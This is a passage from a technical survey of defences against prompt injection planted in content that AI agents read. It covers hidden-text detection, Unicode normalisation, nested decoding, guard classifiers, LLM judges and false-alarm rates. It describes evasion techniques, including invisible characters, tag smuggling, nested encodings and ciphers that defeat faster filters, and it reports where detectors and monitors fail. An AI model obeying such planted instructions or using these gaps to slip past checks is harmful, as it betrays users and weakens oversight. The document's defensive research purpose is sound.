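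The agents ignored all four instructions in each of three set-ups. This was one person's test of one home system, so it is very weak evidence of how often agents follow such instructions. The extraction result probably holds more widely, because extractors generally keep a page's text and discard the styling that hides it.

### Extracting the text that the agent will read

The scanner should extract the same text as the agent. Otherwise it will miss instructions that reach the model, or raise alarms about text the model never receives.

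*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found that ChatGPT could read some hidden text in PDFs that pdftotext, a common extraction program, ignored. A scanner built on pdftotext would have approved those files without checking the hidden text. The simplest remedy is for the harness to scan the exact text it is about to add to the model's input, whichever tool produced it.

The harness has to apply this step to documents as well as to the user's messages, and for indirect injection it matters most in the documents. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* describes a system that normalises and screens what the user types. The system checks retrieved documents separately, against a smaller set of patterns, and the paper mentions no decoding at that point.

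### Marking text that a person could not see

Extracting text discards useful information about which words were hidden. Khodayari and Acharya found that about 87 percent of the 15,387 planted instructions they confirmed on the web were invisible to visitors. Around 70 percent were in places that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (information that a server sends ahead of a page). Unit 42 found much more visible text, but it sampled pages differently, and neither study's results describe the web as a whole.

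Models may benefit from the same information. Khodayari and Acharya gave 13 models 100 pages with planted instructions and asked for summaries. The models followed the instruction in 3.9 percent of runs when they received plain text and in 1.1 percent when they received the page's HTML code. But 20.3 percent of the HTML runs failed because the code was too long for some models. A structured snapshot of the page as displayed gives a better comparison, since only 3.5 percent of those runs failed. With the snapshot, the models again followed the instruction 1.1 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the clues a snapshot keeps about which text is visible. The snapshot may also have left out some of the hidden text, which would lower the rate even if the models were no better at recognizing planted instructions.

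A scanner can look for hidden text by loading the page in a browser and checking each element's size, position and colour against set thresholds. Khodayari and Acharya treated text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a common accessibility minimum. Many people can read text with somewhat lower contrast, so a scanner using that threshold would also mark faint but legible footers as hidden.

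Murray's program, PhantomLint, doesn't need to know how someone hid the text. It works in four steps:

1. It searches each block of extracted text for wording that resembles one of ten stock phrases, such as a request for a positive review.
2. If it finds any, it makes an image of the part of the page that the block occupies.
3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images, on that part.
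4. It reports suspicious words that are in the extracted text but missing from the image.

The program found at least part of the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one. It flagged none of six documents whose instructions were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false. OCR errors on non-English letters caused two, and very small print caused the other.

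These results depend on the stock phrases as well as on the image comparison. Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for similar phrases, so the test shows that the program can find text hidden in many ways, but not that it can recognise unfamiliar wording. The program also took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop, which is fast enough for a journal checking each submission but too slow for an agent that opens dozens of pages for one task.

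Hidden text is often legitimate. Alternative text describes images to blind users, and many pages keep menus and answers to common questions hidden until someone clicks. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of instructions planted in social-media content, found that cleaning up HTML and Unicode made models follow fewer of the planted instructions. It also warned that removing hidden text might make a search system miss relevant passages. Marking the text as hidden instead of removing it avoids that loss and keeps the evidence available to the scanner.

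### Standardising characters

Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, contains many characters that look alike and some that have no visible form. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a", but a rule that searches for the Latin letter will not match it. Normalisation replaces such variants with one standard character and makes the invisible ones visible to the scanner, but each replacement can damage legitimate text.

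| Change | Legitimate text that it damages |
|---|---|
| Converting Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters | Anything written in Russian or Ukrainian |
| Replacing stylised characters with plain ones | Superscripts: 10² becomes 102 |
| Replacing digits that stand for letters | Product codes and version numbers |
| Removing invisible joining characters | Persian, several Indian scripts, and emoji made of several parts |
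| Removing invisible tag characters | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales |

In Persian, for example, an invisible character inside some words stops two neighbouring letters from connecting. Removing it misspells the word.

A scanner can avoid most of this damage by changing only its own copies. The rule engine in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* makes four versions of each input: the original, a standardised version, one with repeated characters shortened, and one in lower case. It checks all 93 of its patterns against each version, for a total of 372 checks. If no version triggers an alarm, the agent can receive the original, with the Russian text intact.

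Some defenders prefer to delete invisible characters before the model reads the text. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* recommends this for tag characters, an invisible set that includes counterparts of ordinary letters. Models can read them, so a message that looks harmless to a person may contain a hidden instruction. Deleting them has little effect on legitimate text, though the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which use tag characters, turn into plain black flags.

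Deleting tag characters can take more than one pass in Java, which stores each one as two halves. Removing one character can bring two stray halves together to form another, so AWS repeats the deletion until the text stops changing and also removes any stray halves.

Characters other than tag characters can also be invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and 130 of them left no visible trace. According to the paper, the result depends on the program that displays the text, so no fixed list of invisible characters will be correct for every program.

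*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting the text both before and after normalisation, recording what changed, and raising an alert if control or formatting characters have disappeared. The scanner can then check where those characters were. A joining character inside a Persian word is ordinary spelling, but a long run of tag characters that doesn't follow a black flag emoji has no common legitimate use.

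### Decoding, and scanning every result

After standardising the characters, the scanner looks for encoded passages. The same rule engine, which has 93 patterns, decodes seven formats, including base64, HTML entities and the percent-encoding used in web addresses.

Recognising an encoded passage is harder than decoding it. The word "password", for instance, is valid base64 and decodes to six meaningless bytes. *InferD* (2026), a study that used decoy AI servers to attract attackers, therefore tried to decode only strings of at least 32 bytes. Its program decoded each one from base64, tried four decompression methods on the result, and then repeated the procedure to catch base64 inside base64. In 24,192 stored requests, this search confirmed the credential-stealing code that a simpler check had already flagged, but found no other attacks. It also found three more encoded passages, which the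 researchers confirmed were valid PNG images with nothing attached at the end.

Suppose someone compresses the sentence "Carry both teapots to the old lighthouse", converts the result to base64 and puts it in a page. A scanner with the teapot rule described earlier finds no match in the original page. On its first pass, it decodes the base64 and gets binary data that begins with the standard marker of a compressed file. On its second, it decompresses that data, recovers the sentence and matches the rule. A third pass finds nothing left to decode, so the scanner stops.

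The scanner has to apply its rules after each pass, because a later pass can make readable text unreadable. ROT13, for example, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it to everything recovers text disguised that way but scrambles plain text. The scanner also has to repeat the character step on each result, since decoded text may contain look-alike or invisible characters.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) recommends repeated decoding before an agent accepts a task, with a higher blocking priority for requests that turn out to involve credentials or outside connections. That seems reasonable, because honest authors have little reason to encode such a request.

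*CASHEWS* reports mixed results from decoding JavaScript packages before a model scans them. A model mistook one obfuscated package for a legitimate advertising tool, but after the code was decoded, the same model recognised that the package sent system information and licence credentials to an outside address. On 512 large files, the full preprocessor cut the share of malicious files that GPT-5.6 Luna missed from 34.9 to 19.3 percent with a single prompt. On the whole collection of 4,884 files, most of them smaller, the share missed rose from 7.3 to 8.0 percent with the single prompt and from 9.5 to 13.1 percent with a three-stage prompt. The preprocessor also removes and shortens code, so decoding may not have caused the increase. *CASHEWS* concludes that the tool is mainly useful for large files.

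### Where to stop

An attacker can nest encodings many layers deep, or supply a small compressed file that expands until it fills the scanner's memory. Trying every decoder on every result also multiplies the number of versions to check. With seven decoders that each produce something new, there are 7 versions after one round, 343 after three and more than 280 million after ten. In practice, most attempts fail or produce nonsense that the scanner can discard, but it still needs to limit how much it decodes.

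*CASHEWS* avoids the multiplication by rewriting a single copy of the file, and stops after 20 rounds. It also caps decompressed output at 8 mebibytes and allows five seconds to run the untrusted set-up code that some disguised strings depend on. Even with these limits, decoding took a median of 17.8 seconds on the large files and more than four minutes on the slowest tenth. A scanner for web pages would need much tighter limits because an agent and its user would be waiting for the result.

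When *CASHEWS* reaches a limit, it leaves the affected code unchanged and continues. This prevents one file from halting the system, but the scanner must not report that file as clean. It should record that part of the content remains unread, so that the harness can withhold the file or send it to a reviewer. Unread content can also be evidence of an attack. In one package, the hidden code was both compressed and base64-encoded. *CASHEWS* failed to decode it and shortened the long string instead, after which one model's estimate of how malicious the file was rose from 0.3 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an ordinary image in an unsupported format would also go unread, so a defender can't treat all unread content as an attack.

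### What the scanner still cannot read

A scanner can undo only the transformations that its designers anticipated. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested a scanner for shopping agents that caught instructions disguised with look-alike letters, zero-width characters or HTML entities. It missed those in base64 or URL encoding, for which it had no decoder. The tests didn't include nested encodings. *InferD* acknowledges a similar gap for any scheme other than base64 and the four compression formats it supports.

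Decoders built for code can also miss plain language. *CASHEWS* restores a base64 string only if the result is valid JavaScript. This is sensible for software packages, but it would leave an English instruction encoded.

Replacing the decoder with a trained model does not solve the problem. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two guard models on 100 harmful requests in 19 disguised forms. These guards screen for dangerous requests rather than planted instructions, but they face the same difficulty. For every cipher tested, each guard blocked at most 2 of the 100 requests.

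The researchers could not determine whether the guards had decoded the ciphers, but they could for text with invisible zero-width characters between the letters. One guard let through 8 requests in 100 and the other 7, even though a probe could detect the harmful content in the guard's internal activations. Removing the invisible characters before classification might therefore help even a guard that can partly decode such text. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier system, DecipherGuard, that fixed much of this weakness in guards by decoding prompts before classifying them.

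Fairoze and colleagues proved in 2026 that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate all adversarial prompts from harmless ones. They then built prompts that the model could decipher but a faster filter could not, and used them to defeat four commercial systems and 14 openly available guards. A scanner much faster than the model will therefore always miss some adversarial prompts, however many decoders it has.

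*CASHEWS* decrypts text encrypted with AES, a standard cipher, only when the file contains everything needed to do so. If the key is somewhere else, the scanner can report that the file contains unreadable data but can't recover the text.

In August 2026, researchers reported that encrypted instructions could make xAI's assistant Grok give away a user's private data (Arntz, 2026, *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*). According to Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft*, xAI had acknowledged the researchers' private report in June but sent no further response, and had taken no action by 25 August.

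### Scanning again after the agent changes something

During a task, an agent may unpack an archive, decode a file, translate a letter, read words from a photograph or join fragments from several pages. Each of these steps can produce an instruction that was not readable when the scanner checked the source. The harness should therefore normalise and scan the result before returning it to the model, even when the agent's own tool produced it.

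Decoded content should keep the trust level of its source. If an agent decodes a stranger's file and saves the output in the user's folder, the words are still the stranger's. A harness that labels content by its current location would treat them as the user's, so harnesses need to carry the original label through each step. Summaries need the label too, because a summary can repeat an instruction in different words.

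The harness can easily scan each decoded result when a tool does the decoding, because the tool's output passes through it. But a language model that decodes content itself may act on the result without writing it out. The harness then has no new text to scan, and its next chance to intervene is when the model requests a tool call.

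## Trained classifiers and language models as judges

After normalising a page, a scanner still has to decide whether the text contains a planted instruction. Two kinds of detector can flag sentences that match no listed phrase. A guard classifier is a small model trained to score how likely a text is to contain an injection. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to assess whether a passage was written to manipulate an agent. Either might respond to what a sentence would make an agent do, or it might only recognise a wider range of wordings than a list can hold.

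### From text to a verdict

The guard described in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is typical. It reads a window of up to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so a harness has to split longer documents. Meta trained it on harmless web text, ordinary requests to language models and known attacks. A classifier of this kind computes a raw number *z* for each window and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

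score = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

A raw number of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, and a raw number of 2 becomes 0.88. The scanner flags the window if the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, sometimes drastically. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran a guard called PIGuard on the outputs of simulated agent tools. At the default threshold, it caught nearly three quarters of the attacks and flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs. At a threshold that limited false positives to 1 percent, it caught 2.1 percent of the attacks. PIGuard scored a banking tool's routine confirmation of a password change at 1.00, so any threshold low enough to catch an attack would also have flagged that message.

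An LLM judge answers a written question instead. The judge in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) applied a two-part test of whom an instruction addresses and what it would cause, and could report manipulation only if both parts held. Liu's judges also received the user's request. Liu compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word to produce a score, on which a threshold could be set.

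A developer can change what a judge looks for by editing the question, but usually has to retrain a guard. Prompt Guard 2's built-in definition covers only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful. Meta dropped another label, for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, because it was too broad to be useful.

### Eleven guards on ordinary contracts

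Contracts are difficult for a guard because they are long and full of legitimate orders, and the other party may have written them. Heimann and colleagues, of the contract-review company Ivo AI, tested eleven openly available guards on 683 private commercial contracts. They also used 510 public contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so others can repeat that part of the study.

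The researchers divided each contract into windows of 512 tokens, or 2,048 for two of the guards, and counted a contract as flagged if any window scored above 0.5. They inserted 14 short texts, one at a time, into 60 contracts from each collection. Nine were attacks that directed an automated reviewer to give a false answer, withhold an answer, or restrict its evidence. Three gave no order but claimed that someone had already settled the matter or excluded it from review. The last two were harmless controls: an ordinary clause about notices and a request that AI reviewers include the contract's date in their summaries.

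The table shows how many unaltered contracts each detector flagged. The paired score measures how reliably a contract with one of the nine attacks scored higher than the same contract without it. A paired score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Detector | Private contracts flagged | Public contracts flagged | Paired score, private | Paired score, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100.00% | 0.681 | 0.563 |
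| deepset | 91.36% | 100.00% | 0.828 | 0.588 |
| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 0.476 | 0.646 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 | 0.519 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42% | 6.08% | 0.702 | 0.652 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 | 0.888 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 0.648 | 0.682 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 | 0.656 |
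| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.504 | 0.506 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.513 | 0.493 |
| Five text patterns | 0.29% | 0.00% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.982 | 0.969 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Splitting long documents into windows causes some of the false alarms. The formula given earlier for repeated attacks applies here, with windows in place of attempts. The median contract in both collections had 13 windows. An error rate of 1 percent per window would cause false alarms on 12 percent of contracts of that length, and on 78 percent of contracts with 152 windows, the length of the longest public one. Errors within one contract are probably not independent, so the real figures would be lower.

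A guard could have a low false positive rate and still fail to detect inserted text. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged no contracts, but it did no better than guessing at telling altered contracts from originals. Several guards' scores depended almost entirely on the contract. On the private contracts, the choice of contract explained 97.6 percent of the variation in ProtectAI v2's scores, and the choice of inserted text explained essentially none.

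Horizon Labs' guard, which the company trained to find attacks inside documents, had the best paired scores of the eleven. But its scores also rose when the researchers inserted the harmless controls, with a paired score of 0.833 on the private contracts. Much of what it detected was therefore the presence of added text, whether or not that text was hostile.

Heimann and colleagues chose the five patterns as a deliberately simple comparison, taking them from public descriptions of known attacks before scoring any contract. The patterns flagged two private contracts and no public ones, and caught two of the nine attacks. Some guards caught more, but every guard that beat the patterns on either false alarms or recall did worse on the other. With its threshold set to allow 1 percent false positives, Horizon Labs caught 38.0 percent of the attacks in private contracts and 31.5 percent in public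 ones.

The false positive rates for the two Claude models may be based on only 60 contracts from each collection. The paper presents them as covering every contract, but 1.67 and 5.00 percent match 1 and 3 contracts out of 60, and no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510. If so, Opus's measured rates of zero are compatible with true rates of up to about 5 percent.

### 504 sentences that separate wording from function

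To find out what the guards were responding to, Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences by combining six purposes, two ways of addressing the reader, two verbs of obligation, three openings and seven contract topics, so they could change one feature while keeping the other four the same. Five of the purposes were harmful, and the sixth was the harmless request for the contract's date.

A detector that recognised what a sentence was meant to do would flag the harmful sentences far more often than the harmless ones, however they were worded. The difference between the two flag rates was 27.9 percentage points for Wolf Defender and ranged from −4.3 to 13.6 points for the other ten guards. It was 94.3 points for Haiku and 97.9 for Opus.

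Wording had a much larger effect on most of the guards. When the researchers put a famous override phrase at the start of a sentence, the larger Prompt Guard 2's score rose by an average of 0.90, for harmful and harmless sentences alike. Those flags are correct by Meta's definition, which ignores harm, but a user can't tell from them whether a document is dangerous. More than half the guards also wrongly lowered a sentence's score when it named an AI system as its reader.

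Several guards recognised little beyond one kind of attack. Of 280 harmful sentences, ProtectAI v1 flagged 29, and 28 of those had the same purpose. It might have learned to recognise that purpose, or only a common phrasing of it. To find out, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra Light write new attacks on other contract topics without seeing the originals. Most guards did about as well as before, but ProtectAI v1 and PIGuard did far worse, so those two had probably learned the phrasing.

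Other studies suggest that guards learn the form of their training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 collections of attacks and harmless text and measured their AUC, the chance that an attack scores higher than a harmless text. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in a standard test, where the training and test examples came from the same collections, than in a test on a collection the classifier had never seen.

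Liu found a similar effect in PIGuard. At a 1 percent false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1 percent of attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks planted in emails, tables and code answers. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, though none of the attack texts used in that test. The training data also contained 53 attacks from another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted that collection's attacks in tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of the attacks in its training data and 55.8 percent of the rest, so training on an attack's text did not help when the surrounding text differed from the training examples.

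Suspicious words can also cause false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The Granite guard flagged 1.77 percent of prompts with one such word and 10.62 percent of those with three. This weakness is common, but two other guards flagged none of the prompts.

### Losing an attack in a long document

Heimann and colleagues scored each attack alone and then inside contracts that the guard had not flagged. Some guards flagged an attack alone but missed it inside a contract. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four blunt attacks alone, but only 2 percent of the contracts containing those three. PIGuard flagged all four alone and 54 percent of the contracts containing them. Horizon Labs also flagged all four alone, and 99 percent of the contracts.

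Length does not explain the guards' poor results on the other five attacks, which resembled ordinary contract language or drafting notes. Of the seven guards that left most contracts unflagged, none recognised more than two of these five, even when shown the attack text alone. Shorter windows might help when surrounding text hides an attack, but not when the guard misses the attack even in isolation. They would also give each document more chances to cause a false alarm. Very short windows would be even worse for Prompt Guard 1, because its flag rate on harmless contract text was 37.3 percentage points higher at 64 tokens than at 96.

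In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found similar extremes when they tested nine detectors on long academic papers, résumés, code reviews and email threads. Two detectors flagged every harmless document, and two others missed every attack. PIShield did better, with no false alarms on 400 harmless documents, but its miss rate ranged from 13 percent in code reviews to 85 percent in emails.

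### How much judges understand

The 504 sentences are strong evidence that the two Claude models respond to more than wording, since the researchers held the wording fixed. Haiku was less reliable with contracts, flagging more than 80 percent of those containing the harmless request for a date, although it had rarely flagged such requests alone. The paper doesn't explain why Haiku treated the two cases differently. Opus did not flag the request in contracts.

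A judge's coverage may also depend on what its prompt asks. Liu tested two much smaller judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They caught between 54 and 78 percent of attacks in tool outputs at a 1 percent false positive rate, while the best guard caught 82.2 percent on one agent benchmark and all the attacks on the other. On BIPIA, one judge caught at least 61 percent of the attacks involving code but only 1 percent of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's question. Liu's prompt asked about unwanted actions, which may explain the difference, but Liu did not test another prompt.

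Even a judge that interprets a sentence perfectly may be unable to determine whether it is true. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind.

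In the contract study, the three claims that a matter was settled or out of scope are a mild form of this problem. The guards almost never caught them, while both Claude models caught some. The cheaper Haiku caught more than Opus, which applied the test too strictly.

### Using one judge to check another

Heimann and colleagues also had Haiku read everything and sent only what it flagged to Opus. On the private contracts, this cascade raised no false alarms, and the flag rate on the harmless request for a date fell from 80 percent to zero. Recall on the nine attacks stayed at 90.0 percent. The cascade cost 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone, while Opus alone cost 6.5 times as much as the cascade.

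A simpler alternative was to accept Haiku's finding only when its reported confidence was at least 95 percent. That saved the 0.02 cents, but recall fell to 84.4 percent and Haiku still flagged the harmless request in 65 percent of contracts.

The cost of a cascade is *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two judges and *p* is the share of text that reaches the second. The researchers measured cost on unaltered contracts, so *p* was small. An attacker could raise *p* by filling documents with suspicious text, but at the study's prices the cascade would remain cheaper than Opus alone until about 85 percent of the text reached Opus. The study did not measure delay, which may matter more than cost to someone waiting for an agent.

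In a cascade, the second judge can clear the first judge's flags but cannot catch attacks the first judge missed, so the cascade usually loses some recall. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example. Auto mode lets the company's coding agent act without asking permission each time, and a judge examines the riskier actions before they happen. Both stages of the judge use Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage gives an immediate yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged.

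| Test | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 52 real actions beyond the user's permission | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95 percent of the false alarms but tripled the number of missed thefts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often real attacks occur and how much damage each one does. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In August 2026, Willison pointed out that auto mode still failed to prevent the action in 11 percent of cases.

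### From biased reviews to stolen data

The attacks in the contract study aimed to bias a review, and none asked an agent to send data anywhere. The false positive rates were measured on harmless contracts, so an agent that reads contracts would face the same false alarms if one of these guards were installed to prevent data theft. The guards would probably also lose signals in long documents and depend on familiar phrasing.

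The recall figures for contract review do not carry over to data theft, because an instruction to steal data usually specifies the data and a destination, which gives a detector more evidence than a clause about how to read a contract. Even within contract review, recall depended on the subject. When Heimann and colleagues rewrote the same attacks to target a question about confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired score on the private contracts rose from 0.369 to 0.765, while deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631. All the contracts were in English and most came from US business, and the researchers wrote the attacks because documented real cases are scarce.

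### Using attention to choose what a judge reads

Another way to reduce the cost of a judge is to have it read only the most suspicious parts of a document. Attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes when a language model processes another, are one way to find those parts. Etteib and colleagues used them in Locate-and-Judge, the detector they built for their survey of 134,934 skills. They assumed that a planted instruction can work only if the agent's model attends to it.

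The program works in four steps:

1. It divides the skill at natural boundaries, such as headings, paragraphs, list items and blocks of code.
2. A small language model reads the skill with a request to understand its operating instructions. The request does not ask whether the skill is malicious.
3. The program averages the attention each token receives in the model's last four layers, adds up the averages within each passage, and keeps the five passages with the highest totals.
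4. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores those passages for malicious instructions. The program flags the skill if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills and 120 harmless ones, this method caught 11 of the malicious skills with no false alarms. The same judge caught 10 when it scored every passage, and a strict set of text patterns caught 4. The attention step let the judge score fewer passages without a visible loss of recall, but a difference of one skill does not show that it improved detection.

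The results from real marketplaces were more favourable. They compare Locate-and-Judge with the same judge reading each skill in full.

| Confirmed malicious skills | Number | Caught by Locate-and-Judge | Caught by full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious | 49 | 84% | 90% |
| Disguised as ordinary tools | 82 | 83% | 45% |
| Disguised and aimed at stealing credentials | 35 | 89% | 37% |
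| All malicious | 131 | 83% | 62% |

The third row is a subset of the second. Etteib and colleagues attribute the third row's large difference to credential thieves hiding their instructions in pages of harmless documentation. A judge reading a whole skill can miss these instructions, much as the guards did in contracts.

These percentages overstate recall for both methods because the table includes only skills that at least one of them flagged, which leaves out malicious skills that both missed. The laboratory recall of 52 percent does not have this problem, but it is based on only 21 attacks, which the researchers planted themselves.

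Locate-and-Judge missed 22 of the 131 skills. Thirteen of those were installers with an encoded command on a single line, which the program had not separated from the surrounding text. Full reading caught all 22. Locate-and-Judge's attention-based scan cost about $34 for the whole collection and full reading cost about $76, so a marketplace could run both for about $110.

Attention can also help a judge that knows the user's task. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) traced an agent's proposed action back to the passages that received the most attention while the model produced it. A judge then compared those passages with the user's request and a written set of rules. One rule exempts instructions that the task requires, which addresses the main weakness of detectors that see only the text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, the success rate of attacks fell from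 22 percent to 1 percent or less. The agent completed 71 percent of its harmless tasks, compared with 73 percent without the detector.

### Objections to relying on a judge

A judge has to read the hostile text, so the text may manipulate the judge as well as the agent. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) cites research in which trivial inputs, such as the word "Solution", led grading models to give a passing verdict. The paper proposes presenting untrusted text to a judge as the output of a tool, so the judge treats it as material to examine. That may help, but the earlier experiments with role tags suggest that a label offers only partial protection.

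A developer can limit the damage a manipulated judge can do by giving it no tools and accepting only answers in a fixed format. The judge could still approve a dangerous page, but it could not send data anywhere itself.

In Anthropic's auto mode, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or tool outputs such as web pages. If instructions on a page lead the agent to try to post a file of passwords, the judge receives the attempted post, which the user never requested, without the page's text. However, the judge can't check whether a name or number in a tool call came from a genuine record. This protection works only for judges that evaluate actions, because a judge that evaluates documents has to read them.

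Attackers can also adapt to a detector they know, as Meta warns about its own guard. Recall on a fixed set of attacks may therefore overstate the detector's protection.

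## False alarms when real attacks are rare

Attacks were common in most of the test collections described so far. In *MalSkillBench*, for example, nearly half the skills were malicious. In ordinary use, an agent may read thousands of harmless documents for every hostile one. A detector that did well in a test can then be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm.

### One hundred attacks in a million documents

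Suppose an organisation's agents read one million documents, 100 of which contain an attack. A detector with 90 percent recall finds 90 of the attacks. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags mark real attacks, so its precision is 0.9 percent. A reviewer spending one minute on each flag would need about 168 hours.

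| False positive rate | Attacks found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Better recall would hardly help. With a 1 percent false positive rate, a detector that found all 100 attacks would still have a precision of only 1.0 percent. If π is the share of documents that contain an attack, *R* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

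precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*f*).

When attacks are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, and precision depends mainly on how π compares with *f*. If *f* is much larger than π, most alarms will be false.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting intruders in computer networks. Erbacher (2022) complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers still lacked a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

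An injection detector can score well in published tests and still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim (*PIDS-Bench*, 2026) trained a guard that scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. They calculated that its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are injections, would be 89.3 percent if one input in ten were an injection, but 7.0 percent if one in 1,000 were.

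*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that examine records of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors ranked an attack above a harmless session 88 percent of the time, but if 2 percent of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. At that rate, between 3.9 and 11.7 percent of its alerts would be real attacks, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

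### How rare planted instructions are on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues measured how common planted instructions are on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive, and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 of them, or about 8 per million. Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions they confirmed across all their sources were attempts to extract information, and 9 of those 13 asked for the AI system's own standing instructions rather than anyone's secrets.

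At 8 affected pages per million, a detector with 90 percent recall and a 0.1 percent false positive rate would have a precision of about 0.7 percent. The phrase search used to estimate that prevalence was much more precise. It matched 20,350 pages, and reviewers confirmed nearly half of them, so it wrongly flagged only about 9 pages per million. A test on a few hundred documents is too small to measure a rate that low. The search's recall is unknown, however, and 8 per million is a minimum because the search could find only instructions that contained one of 3,963 listed phrases.

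An agent may also face an attack rate very different from the web's average. For example, an attacker who wants one company's data can email only that company. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends that testers report precision across a plausible range of base rates, and separately for kinds of request whose rates differ.

### Errors across the pieces of a document

A scanner that divides a document into pieces has a chance to make a mistake on each one. The formula for repeated attacks applies here too. If each of *n* harmless pieces has an independent chance *f* of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

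1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a scanner wrongly flags 0.5 percent of clean pieces and each document has 40 pieces, it will flag about 18 percent of clean documents, or about 182,000 in a million. To wrongly flag only 1 percent of clean documents, it could flag only about one clean piece in 4,000.

Agents' tasks have the same problem, because each tool output is another chance for a false alarm. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks, producing 339 harmless outputs, and counted a task as stopped if a detector flagged any of its outputs. The predictions in the table use the average of 3.5 outputs per task.

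| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped, predicted | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

The formula overestimates the damage most for PIGuard and Prompt Guard 1, probably because their false alarms cluster in certain tasks. Even so, both detectors would have stopped more than half of the tasks that contained no attack.

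A false positive rate measured on ordinary prose is a poor predictor of the rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but 30.1 percent of the tool outputs. An output's format alone can cause a false alarm. When Liu removed the field names from structured outputs, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, while its recall stayed at about 74 percent.

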